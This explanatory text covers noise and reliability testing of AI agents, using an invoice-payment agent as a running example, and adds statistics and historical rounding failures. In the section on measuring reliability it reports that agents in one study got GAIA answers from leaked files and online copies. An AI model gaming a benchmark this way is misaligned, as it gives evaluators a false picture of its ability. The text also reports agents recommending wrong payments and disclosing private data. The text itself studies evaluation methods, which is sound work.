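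Shadow running avoids several weaknesses of a backtest. The system gets its inputs as they are at that moment, with their real delays and missing values, so nobody has to rebuild old records. The outcome hasn't happened yet, so it can't be in the model's training data or on a web page. The cases come from the place where the system will be used. A shadow run at Michigan could have revealed the first version's low accuracy before any nurse received an alert.

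But a silent run in 2019 would not have predicted the surge in alerts in 2020, because a silent run covers only the weeks in which it takes place. It also can't show how people respond to the system. Doctors may ignore a correct alert after 24 false ones, and clerks may stop checking invoices once an agent seems reliable. A silent run also can't supply missing outcomes, such as whether the applicants a lender refused would have repaid.

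Like a replay, a shadow test can't show how suppliers would reply to an AI agent's emails, because the operators have to block those emails. To see the replies, and whether fraudsters change their methods, the company has to let the agent handle some invoices for real.

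## How is artificial noise designed, and how is its effect measured?

A backtest or shadow run contains only the mishaps that occurred in those cases. Testers can use synthetic noise to add others, such as a misread scan or a failed lookup, and can often find a fault in the agent without knowing the right decision.

### Testing without a reference answer

In metamorphic testing, testers compare a program's outputs on related inputs instead of checking each output against a known answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed this method for programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. If every link in the network works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so a program that gives two different distances has a fault.

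Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, as an implication:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,x_2)\Rightarrow\mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),f(x_2))$$

Here $x_1$ is the original case, $x_2$ is the changed version and $f$ is the system under test. If $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds between the inputs, $\mathcal{R}_o$ must hold between the outputs. For example, if $x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$, the two outputs should be the same.

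An invariance test changes something that should not affect the agent's decision, such as the date format, the order of the tax and net amount lines, or the wording of the request ("deal with this bill" instead of "process this invoice"). If the agent pays one version and holds the other, at least one decision is wrong.

A directional test changes something that should matter, and testers expect the decision to change in a particular way. If they replace the supplier's account number with one the company has never seen, an agent that paid the invoice should now hold it. Some directional tests only check that the decision does not change in a particular way. For instance, removing the delivery note should never turn a hold into a payment.

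Testers need both invariance and directional tests, because a program that pays every invoice unread passes every invariance test but fails the directional test with the false account number. Directional tests also give testers more bad invoices. The backtest has only 12, but testers can put a false account number on each of the 1,988 good ones. The result measures how well the agent catches that trick, but not how well it catches tricks the testers didn't think of.

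CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, combined invariance and directional tests with simple checks of basic skills. Cho and colleagues have since collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. Most require the output to stay the same when the input changes, and the next most common kind requires the output to change. A major advantage of metamorphic testing is that testers can generate huge numbers of tests without checking each answer by hand, according to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026).

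Testers still have to check some cases, because a change meant to be harmless may alter the meaning. "3 March" can safely become "03/03", but if "4 March" becomes "04/03", an American reader will take it for 3 April. Cho and colleagues examined 937 apparent failures by hand and found that many were false alarms.

### Where the noise enters

Noise can enter through the request, the data, the tool results or the infrastructure that connects the agent to its tools.

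| Where it enters | Invoice example | What a sound agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A clerk adds irrelevant remarks | Decides as before |
| Data | A scan shows the letter O for a zero in the order number | Recognises the error and decides as before |
| Tool results | The delivery note arrives with half its lines missing | Looks it up again, or holds the invoice |
| Infrastructure | The lookup of bank details times out | Tries again, or holds the invoice |

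The last column affects scoring. If the bank details never arrive, an agent that holds a good invoice is being careful, and counting this as an error would reward reckless agents. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which changed decisions they will accept.

Researchers classify noise differently. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into user noise and tool noise. User noise covers requests that are vague, contradictory or padded, that drift off topic, or that test the agent's limits. Tool noise covers failed calls and replies that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded.

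*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that operate websites, instead classifies noise by the stage of an agent's work that it disrupts. Some changes affect what the agent sees, such as shifted or rotated page elements. Others affect which action it should choose, such as a button that now needs a double click, or whether the action takes effect, such as a click that fails at random. Each task also has a clean version, so testers can see which stage causes the trouble. An agent that does badly only when clicks fail probably isn't checking whether its actions worked.

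### How strong the noise should be

ImageNet-C, a 2019 test of image classifiers, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, at five levels of severity each. For agents, Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, defines two scales that run from 0 to 1. The perturbation level $\varepsilon$ describes changes to the request:

$$\varepsilon=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{change } i \text{ applied}]$$

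Each kind of change has a weight $w_i$, which counts toward the noise level only if testers applied that change. At a noise level of 0.1, the experiments used synonyms, new date formats and reordered conditions. At 0.2, they also used irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through the task.

These levels rank the tests but don't measure disruption, so 0.2 is not twice as disruptive as 0.1. The paper is also inconsistent about which changes each level includes. Its formal definition puts reordering at 0.2 and paraphrases at 0.3, a level that Gupta never ran. Anyone comparing two agents at "level 0.2" needs the list of changes as well as the number.

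The fault intensity $\lambda$ sets the probability that a tool call goes wrong. A value of 0.1 stands for 5–10% of calls, 0.2 for 15–20% and 0.3 for 25–30%. The software settings for 0.2 use 17.5%. If the invoice agent makes three lookups, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

$$1-(1-0.175)^3\approx 44\%$$

With ten lookups it is 85%. At the same setting, an agent that double-checks its facts therefore meets more faults than one that doesn't.

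### Keeping the task solvable

If noise removes information that the agent needs and can't get elsewhere, every agent will fail, and testers learn nothing about which one is robust. Wang and colleagues therefore require every noisy task to remain solvable. They have a language model write the noise, and they adjust its instructions $\theta$ to do as much damage as possible within that limit:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},G(x;\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to } G(x;\theta)\text{ being solvable}$$

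Here $x$ is the original request or tool result, $G(x;\theta)$ is its noisy version, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ is the resulting loss of performance in a reference agent, $A_{\text{ref}}$. The researchers then keep the instructions fixed for every agent they test.

They do not describe how they check solvability, and one of their examples shows how difficult that can be. A passenger asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The true record lists one, but the noisy tool result gives three. An agent that answers "three" has read the tool result correctly. It could find the right answer only if a second lookup returned the true record or something else in the conversation revealed the error.

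Bai and colleagues offer more direct evidence from computer science graduate students, who did the same tasks as the agents and passed every checkpoint, both without noise and under all six kinds of noise. When actions failed with a probability of 35%, the students needed an average of 10.3 steps instead of 7.0. An invoice company could likewise give a sample of its noisy invoices to an experienced clerk. If the clerk can't tell whether to pay an invoice, the reference answer should be to hold it.

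### Measuring the effect

Testers first choose what to compare. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) scores a solution by how closely its text resembles a reference solution, so an answer with the wrong final figure may still score well. Gupta compares the end state instead, such as whether the right flight is booked for the right passenger. For the invoice agent, the end state is whether money left the company and which account received it.

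The simplest measure is the ratio of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it. Princeton's *Methodology*, an online guide to reliability metrics for agents, caps it at 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}},\,1\right)$$

An agent that falls from 98.0% to 96.5% scores 0.985. Capping the ratio at 1 introduces a small bias. Even if noise has no effect on an agent, chance will push some ratios above 1 and others below. The cap lowers the high ratios to 1 but leaves the low ones unchanged, so the average over many tests falls below 1.

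When testers use several kinds of noise, they can report average or worst-case success. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent gets case $i$ right under noise $j$ and 0 otherwise, with $n$ cases and $m$ kinds of noise:

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}s_{ij}\qquad\text{worst case}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_j s_{ij}$$

Suppose the agent gets 60 of the 2,000 invoices wrong under each of five rewordings. Its average success rate is 97%. Its worst-case rate, the share of invoices it gets right under all five rewordings, is also 97% if it gets the same 60 wrong each time, but only 85% if it gets no invoice wrong more than once. The worst-case rate matters most when someone can choose the wording, as a fraudster can.

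The flip rate needs no reference answers, because it compares the decision on the original, $d_i$, with the decision on the noisy version, $d_i'$:

$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[d_i\neq d_i']$$

Testers can also run each case several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all $k$ succeed. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

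$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\qquad \text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 6 successes in 8 runs and $k=2$, pass@k is 96% and pass^k is 54%. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best of several attempts, such as writing code that has to pass a test. Pass^k suits payments, because a company can't pay an invoice several times and keep only the best result.

Pass^k also distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. If two agents are each 98% accurate, pass^8 is 98% for one that always fails on the same invoices, but only 85% for one that fails on random invoices in each run. Gupta combines these ideas in a "reliability surface", $R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)$, which gives pass^k at each level of rewording and faults. Gupta's experiments used only two runs per setting.

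To score an agent's consistency on a task, Princeton divides the variance of the results across $K$ runs by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successes, and subtracts the ratio from 1. But the variance formula it uses gives $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so whenever the runs disagree, the ratio exceeds 1 and the score, which can't go below zero, is zero (ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero). An agent that succeeds nine times in ten therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds five times in ten.

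### Comparing noise with an identical rerun

Agents can change their decisions even without noise, so testers need a rerun baseline, which is how often the decision flips between two runs on identical inputs. De Zarzà and colleagues include an unchanged version of each problem for this purpose. Cho and colleagues ran a test that left the input unchanged, and the two outputs failed to match in 10% of pairs. The failure rate was 15% with simulated scanning errors and 21% with typing errors, so about half of the failures attributed to typing errors might have happened anyway.

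In the invoice example, suppose testers run the agent on noisy versions of all 2,000 invoices and again on the originals. They compare both runs with the earlier run, in which the agent got 1,960 right.

| | With noise | Identical rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions broken | 45 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions repaired | 15 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| Flip rate | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Accuracy stayed the same in the rerun even though 40 decisions changed, so measuring accuracy alone would miss those changes. The flip rate alone would overstate the effect of noise, because 60 decisions changed with noise and about 40 changes were to be expected without it.

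McNemar's test checks whether the fall in accuracy could be due to chance. It ignores the 1,940 invoices on which the noisy run agreed with the first run. If noise made no difference, each of the other 60 would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With $b$ broken and $c$ repaired decisions, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(45-15)^2}{60}=15$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about 1 in 10,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0001). The 1.5-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.3 points. The statistic is zero for the rerun.

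The evidence that noise caused more flips is weaker. Flips rose from 40 to 60, and the standard error of that difference is about 10 if the two sets of flips are independent. The balance between breaks and repairs changed most clearly, from 20 of each to 45 breaks and 15 repairs.

McNemar's test can mislead if developers chose the first run because it scored well, because any later run would then tend to break more decisions than it repaired, even without noise. The even split between broken and repaired decisions in the rerun shows no sign of this. The test also assumes that the invoices are independent, as do the confidence intervals for the backtest.

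The totals also don't show which decisions went from right to wrong. All 45 could be good invoices that the agent now holds, which takes up some of the clerks' time, or they could include several of the ten bad invoices it had caught. Testers should count the bad invoices separately, though ten cases are few for a significance test. Even if the agent let five of the ten through under noise and still missed the two it had missed before, an exact McNemar's test would give p = 0.06.

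### Does invented noise resemble real errors?

The main objection to these tests is that testers invent the noise. An agent may have trouble with scrambled letters that no supplier would send, and testers may leave out a common fault that the agent handles badly.

One way to design artificial noise is to base it on logged errors. Wang and colleagues hand-labelled the problems in a large set of records of people using agents, counted them, and kept the kinds that were both common and harmful as their noise categories. The records support their choice of categories but not the strength of the noise within each one, which they tuned to do the most damage to a strong agent. The resulting fall in accuracy is therefore better read as a stress test than as a forecast of how agents will do in ordinary use.

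For a forecast, testers can weight each result by how often the error occurs. Suppose the company's logs show that 90% of invoices arrive clean, 8% have scanning errors and 2% run into a failed lookup. If the agent's accuracy is 98%, 96.5% and 80% on these groups, its expected accuracy is

$$0.90\times0.98+0.08\times0.965+0.02\times0.80\approx 97.5\%$$

The 80% looks alarming but lowers the total by less than half a point.

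If errors come in clusters, artificial noise has to reproduce more than their frequency. When each lookup has an independent 5% chance of failing, a lookup and its retry will both fail on average once in 400 attempts. During an outage, every retry fails, even if the average failure rate over the month is still 5%. Wang and colleagues say future tests should model intermittent failures and combinations of several kinds of noise, among other things.

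Logs also miss errors that nobody noticed. A timeout leaves an error message, but if a scanner reads $1,900 as $7,900 and the company pays it, the record shows an ordinary invoice for $7,900.

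## What have noise tests shown about AI agents?

The most detailed noise test of agents so far is the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. Its final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents handled broken tools well and reworded requests less well, and they often gave different results when nothing had changed.

The Princeton team used two sets of tasks. They took 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. These questions call for web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline tasks from τ-bench, the agent handles customer service, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The team used only 26 of these 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

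Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword each request in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed names and data formats in the tools. Agents also rated their confidence after finishing, and a language model searched the records for broken rules. From these runs, the researchers calculated twelve measures: four of consistency, three of robustness, three of how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, and two of safety.

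### Rewording did more harm than broken tools

Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy with noise divided by its accuracy without noise, capped at 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, lists the scores for all 15 agents.

| Kind of noise | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Changed tool interfaces | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
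| Reworded requests | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

An agent that solves 75% of tasks and scores 0.86 on rewording solves 64.5% of the reworded tasks. All 15 agents scored lower on rewording than on tool faults. Chance would rarely produce such a uniform result, but the agents were tested on the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive. One likely reason is that an agent gets an error message when a tool fails, so it can try again, but gets no such message when it misreads a reworded request. If the tool faults are independent, the second attempt fails only one time in five.

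The ranking also depends on how much noise the testers added, and no common scale exists for comparing a fully reworded request with a one-in-five failure rate for tool calls. A long outage, or a lookup that returned a wrong figure without an error message, might have done more harm than any paraphrase. Some paraphrases may also have changed the task slightly, as happened in many of the apparent failures that Cho and colleagues checked by hand.

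The invoice company can avoid much of this problem by wording its requests to the agent the same way every time. It can't control how suppliers write their emails, so a rewording test is more useful for those emails.

### Different results from identical runs

The study measures outcome consistency by how often an agent succeeds on repeated attempts at one task. After four readers reported the flaw in its original formula, which scored every mixed result as zero, Princeton replaced it with

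$$C=(2\hat p-1)^2$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of successes. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent's score is the average over its tasks.

These averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent at 0.55 had the highest robustness score, 0.99. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers added noise, yet it gave the same result in all five identical runs on at most about half of the tasks. Robustness scores compare totals, so changes that cancel out don't affect them.

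Between runs, agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, they averaged 0.84 for the mix of actions and 0.70 for the sequence. The amount of text they generated and the computing they used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

The researchers got these results even though they had set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. They warn that agents may be less reliable in ordinary use, where a higher temperature sometimes gives better answers.

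Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, so its runs differ more. Another possible reason is that a weak model fails hard tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solved 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, better than ten of the other 14 agents. A high consistency score therefore counts in an agent's favor only if its accuracy is also high.

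### Did reliability rise with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

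Even the small gain may owe more to accuracy than to steadier behaviour. Averaging the dashboard's figures for the five most accurate agents and the five least accurate gives this comparison:

| | Five most accurate | Five least accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 33% |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Predictability | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.73 |

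About 70% of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, which is 1 minus the average Brier loss of the agent's stated confidence. This measure depends on accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of it. For example, an agent that always claims to be certain has a loss of 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its predictability score equals its accuracy.

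The three most accurate agents solved 79% to 80% of their tasks and scored 0.80 to 0.81 for predictability. They would have scored almost as well by reporting complete certainty on every task.

Their confidence ratings were also a poor guide to which tasks they had got wrong. On average across the 15 agents, a successful task had a higher rating than a failed one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the most accurate agent, the figure was only 54%. Ratings like these would be little help to an invoice company that wanted its agent to pay when confident and ask a clerk when unsure.

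Calibration, which compares average confidence with average success, improved in newer models. But a well-calibrated agent's confidence ratings can still be useless for deciding which tasks to check. If an agent solves 80% of its tasks and rates its confidence at 80% on every one, its calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't distinguish its successes from its failures.

Faults in the tests also affected some of these measures. While preparing the final version, the researchers found three ways agents could get help with GAIA's answers. A file the agents could open contained the right answer, the paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases the agent had gone straight to one of these copies. The researchers closed all three routes before publishing the new results.

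They also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. A fault like that lowers accuracy but can raise measured consistency, because the agent fails the same tasks in every run.

When the researchers removed the 24 τ-bench tasks with errors in the answer key, accuracy rose for every agent and predictability improved for almost all of them. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, which suggests that the faulty tasks had little effect on the findings about rewording and repeated runs.

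The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, and the team ran each with only one kind of agent software. The dashboard's figures may also understate robustness on routine work. When an agent can barely do a task, a small change of wording may be enough to make it fail. An invoice agent that is right 98% of the time is probably less sensitive to such changes, so multiplying its accuracy by 0.86 would not give a sensible forecast.

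### Failures that come back

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges. The tasks are based on more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. Each task starts in a folder of realistic files, typically 188, some of which are outdated or contradictory. This noise is part of the task, so there is no clean version for comparison, but repeated attempts at the same task show how much results vary when nothing changes.

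The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran in only four of them. With three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each, there were 53,100 runs in total.

GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of attempts. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. These three rates determine how often it passed exactly once or twice. The last column below shows the results expected if each attempt independently had a 62.5% chance of passing.

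| Passes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Astra's failures cluster heavily on particular tasks, and so do the other models'. Averaged over all 59 pairings of model and harness, agents passed 44.4% of single attempts. They passed 61.2% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 28.2% all three times. If every attempt had an independent 44.4% chance of passing, they would have passed about 83% of tasks at least once and 9% all three times.

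This limits what a company can gain by running an agent three times and taking the majority decision. If Astra's errors were independent from one attempt to the next, it would get at least two of three attempts right on 68% of tasks. It did so on 64%, hardly better than a single attempt.

The same figures show how often results change when a task is simply rerun. Astra's three attempts did not all agree on 26.3% of tasks. In each of those cases, two of the three possible pairs of attempts differ, so two attempts at the same task disagree about 17.5% of the time. The rate across all combinations of model and harness is 22%. If testers added noise to these tasks and 17% of Astra's results changed, that would not be evidence that the noise had any effect.

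Total scores hide most of this movement. For a given model and harness, the pass rate typically varied by only about two percentage points across the first three attempts, because lost passes and new ones largely cancelled out.

A rerun baseline can be inexpensive. Koc and colleagues estimate that an attempt costs $1.10 with Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed 61.4% of attempts. If each invoice took about as much work as one of their tasks, rerunning all 2,000 invoices would cost about $2,200 with Astra or $380 with Sol, plus grading.

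### How much of the variation comes from the grader?

GPT-6.1 Sol graded the results for 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own results. A task typically has seven or eight criteria, and an attempt must meet all of them to pass. When the researchers had the same 40 submissions graded repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail, so some of the 17.5% disagreement between attempts comes from the grader. Random grading errors spread failures across tasks, so Astra's real failures may cluster even more than the table suggests.

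Strict criteria have the opposite effect, because every attempt can fail on the same requirement. One task asks the agent to pick a restaurant for dinner and name the files behind its choice. Together, the models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the models didn't name the required sources. Without the criteria on naming sources, Astra's overall pass rate would have been 70.5%.

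Whether that requirement is too strict depends on the work. An auditor may need to know which delivery note justified a payment, but a dinner guest probably doesn't care which file listed the opening hours.

Human graders who could not see the model's verdicts agreed with those verdicts on 250 of 278 individual criteria. The graders confirmed 186 of the model's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so the model was harsher than they were. These figures can't be converted into an error rate for whole tasks, because the researchers chose the sample to include a set mix of passes and fails.

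### Wrong payments

On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common way for agents to break the rules. In the ShellBench task closest to the invoice example, agents had to reconcile freight charges. The grader found that the agent had recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 attempts (40%). This figure comes from a single task and includes both weak and strong models, so it isn't a general error rate for invoice agents. Human graders confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked across all tasks, so the true share could be well below 40%.

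Of the 26,151 attempts that met every criterion for correct work, 9.9% still broke a safety criterion, for example by disclosing private information in a reply.

### Changing the software around the model

The choice of harness made little difference on average. Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the mean pass rate for each harness ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%. The choice mattered much more for some models. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2% of attempts in Anthropic's Claude Code and 62.6% to 64.7% in the other four harnesses. This gap of at least nine points is several times the usual variation between attempts.

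That looks worse than what Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found when they changed names and formats in tool interfaces, where agents kept about 95% of their accuracy. But a new harness changes the instructions, tools and software all at once, so nobody can tell which of these hurt Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better in Claude Code than it did on average, so Claude Code isn't simply a bad harness. A company should run its noise tests on the combination of model and harness it plans to use.

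Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses they tested. OpenClaw had the highest average, by 0.01 percentage points, but dropped to fourth when the researchers removed the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information. The harnesses' scores are too close to show that any of them is better than the others.

### Testing consistency on easy questions

The ShellBench tasks are long, and an agent has many chances to go wrong in a folder of 188 files. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a much simpler test, with 544 elementary questions, some with images, covering 20 basic abilities. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The test checks whether a model answers such questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time.

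An unclear task or a disputed judgement is unlikely to explain a wrong answer on this test, so it usefully complements the ones above. Google says that leading models have made significant progress on it in six months. It has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. This keeps the test difficult, but new questions are then chosen because models fail them. A model that misses 10% of them might miss a much smaller share of the questions people actually ask.

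### When a steady score is a bad sign

An agent can also be stable because it barely responds to its inputs. In TraderBench, a 2026 test of trading agents, eight of 13 models scored almost the same at every noise level because they hardly changed their strategy. They would look nearly perfect if judged by the robustness ratio.

Directional tests expose such agents. If prices fall sharply and the agent trades exactly as before, its steadiness under noise is no recommendation.

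A large effect can be just as misleading if the change to the input wasn't harmless. Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models recommend whether to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. Summarising the company's report first changed between a quarter and a third of the recommendations, while rerunning the models on the unchanged report changed about one in ten. If the rerun figure is accurate, ordinary variation between runs can't explain the difference of roughly 15 to 23 percentage points.

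But a summary leaves things out, and a model that no longer sees a warning about debt may reasonably change its recommendation. To tell whether the agent or the summary caused the change, testers would have to check whether the summary still contained the facts behind the first recommendation. Similarly, an invoice agent that reads a summary of each delivery note may pay in full for goods that never arrived if the summary drops the line that says two boxes were missing.

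## What does rounding do to a decision?

A summary can also change a decision by rounding a number. Suppose again that invoices above $10,000 need a second signature, and a summary lists a $10,020 invoice as "about $10,000". An agent that works from the summary will skip the second signature. The same can happen when a tool reports amounts in whole hundreds, or when the agent rounds a figure in its own notes.

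Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step $h$ changes a number by at most $h/2$. If the amounts lie evenly across each step, every error between $-h/2$ and $h/2$ is equally likely, and the variance of the errors is

$$\frac{1}{h}\int_{-h/2}^{h/2}e^2\,de=\frac{h^2}{12}$$

Rounding to the nearest $100 gives an error of at most $50, with a standard deviation of about $29. It can change the decision only for invoices within $50 of the cut-off.

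Suppose 200 of the 2,000 invoices are spread evenly between $9,000 and $11,000, or one for every $10. Rounding turns every amount between $9,950 and $10,050 into $10,000. About five of these invoices are for more than $10,000 and should get a second signature, but they don't get one because their rounded amounts are no longer above the cut-off. The five or so just below the cut-off didn't need a second signature and still don't. Rounding therefore flips decisions only towards less checking.

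### Why random noise is a poor stand-in

A tester might imitate this rounding by adding a random amount of up to $50 either way, which has the same maximum error and variance. An invoice $d$ above the cut-off then loses its second signature with probability $(50-d)/100$. This probability averages 25% over the five invoices, so about 1.25 of them lose their second signature. By symmetry, about 1.25 invoices below the cut-off gain one they don't need.

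| | Signatures lost | Signatures gained | Total flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest $100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Random noise of up to $50 either way | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Rounding down to whole hundreds | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The noise test finds only a quarter of the signatures lost to ordinary rounding, and it makes the errors look balanced.

The effect of rounding depends on where the limit lies between two rounded values. If the limit were $10,050, rounding to the nearest $100 would flip almost no invoices, because amounts below it become $10,000 or less and amounts above it become $10,100 or more. Averaged over every possible position of the limit, rounding flips 2.5 invoices, the same as random noise. But companies tend to set limits at round numbers, where rounding flips the most. If the rule were "$10,000 or more", the five flips would all go the other way.

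Random noise can also cause false alarms. A supplier who knows the limit may bill $9,990 to stay under it. Rounding doesn't change whether that invoice needs a second signature, but random noise of up to $50 pushes it over the limit 40% of the time.

### Building a rounding test

Testers should apply the same rounding as the real system, at the same point in the process and with the same rule for ties. When rounding to the nearest $100, an invoice for exactly $10,050 becomes $10,100 if ties round up, but $10,000 if ties go to the even number of hundreds.

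Past cases alone are not enough because too few lie near the cut-off. Five flips in 2,000 invoices would be hard to distinguish from the 40 that changed in the identical rerun. Testers therefore need to write extra cases on both sides of the limit and of the rounding boundary, such as $9,999.99, $10,000.01, $10,049.99 and $10,050.01. They take the reference answers from the exact amounts and count lost and gained signatures separately.

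They should also keep the format the same, because replacing "$10,020.00" with "10k" changes the layout as well as the value. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) measured how much layout can affect the decisions of seven models that classify rows of a table. Sending the same request again changed between 0% and 13.3% of decisions, depending on the model. Rewriting each row as a list of names and values changed 14.0% to 21.3%.

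Scoring software can also misread an unrounded answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax question with a reference answer of $259,487 and an allowed error of about 10%. A model answered $259,487.13, but the scorer deleted the decimal point, read the answer as 25,948,713 and marked it wrong.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports a similar fault in its own test of tool-using agents. Some reference answers were averages such as 7.76, so a model that rounded an intermediate figure to one decimal place got a different final answer and failed. This accounted for 14 of the 96 arithmetic failures recorded in the first full run. The revised test uses reference answers that this kind of rounding can't affect. That makes sense for a test of arithmetic, but a test of the signature rule should keep the cases where intermediate rounding changes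 the decision.

Rounding can also change the result of comparing a value with a cut-off. Computers usually store numbers in binary, where most decimal fractions have no exact form. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a rule for values "above 0.3" applies when it shouldn't. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of language models that review code, avoids this problem by using the exact decimal cut-off printed in the model's instructions. Payment software can avoid it by counting in whole cents.

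### When small errors add up

Rounding a number to the nearest step of size $h$ changes it by at most $h/2$, but a program that rounds a running total after every update can build up a much larger error. If it rounds to the nearest step, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the total error after $n$ independent updates has a standard deviation of $h\sqrt{n/12}$. If it always rounds down, it loses about $h/2$ per update, or $nh/2$ in total.

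The Vancouver Stock Exchange set a new index at 1000.000 in 1982 and updated it after every transaction, according to Saarland University's *The Software Horror Picture Show*. Floyd (1985) quotes a *Toronto Star* report from November 1983 on what went wrong. The exchange calculated the index to four decimal places but dropped the last digit instead of rounding. After 22 months the index was 574.081 points below its correct value of 1098.892.

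Floyd checked whether such tiny losses could explain the shortfall. Dropping the digit in the fourth decimal place loses 0.00045 on average, so it would take about 2,200 updates to lose a point. That fits the newspaper's report of up to 3,000 updates a day and a loss of about a point a day. At this rate, the full shortfall would take about 1.28 million updates.

Rounding to the nearest thousandth would have prevented nearly all of this, provided that ties went up and down equally often. The total error would typically have been about a third of a point. Always rounding ties up would have added about 64 points, because when only one digit is dropped, one update in ten is a tie, which creates an upward bias of 0.00005 per update on average.

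A similar error had fatal results in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, traces the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to a 24-bit number for its calculations. The report's figures imply that each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds short, which is the same error that results from cutting off the binary form of one-tenth after 23 places.

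The system used the time to predict where the radar should look for the missile next, so the search area moved away from the missile as the clock error grew.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

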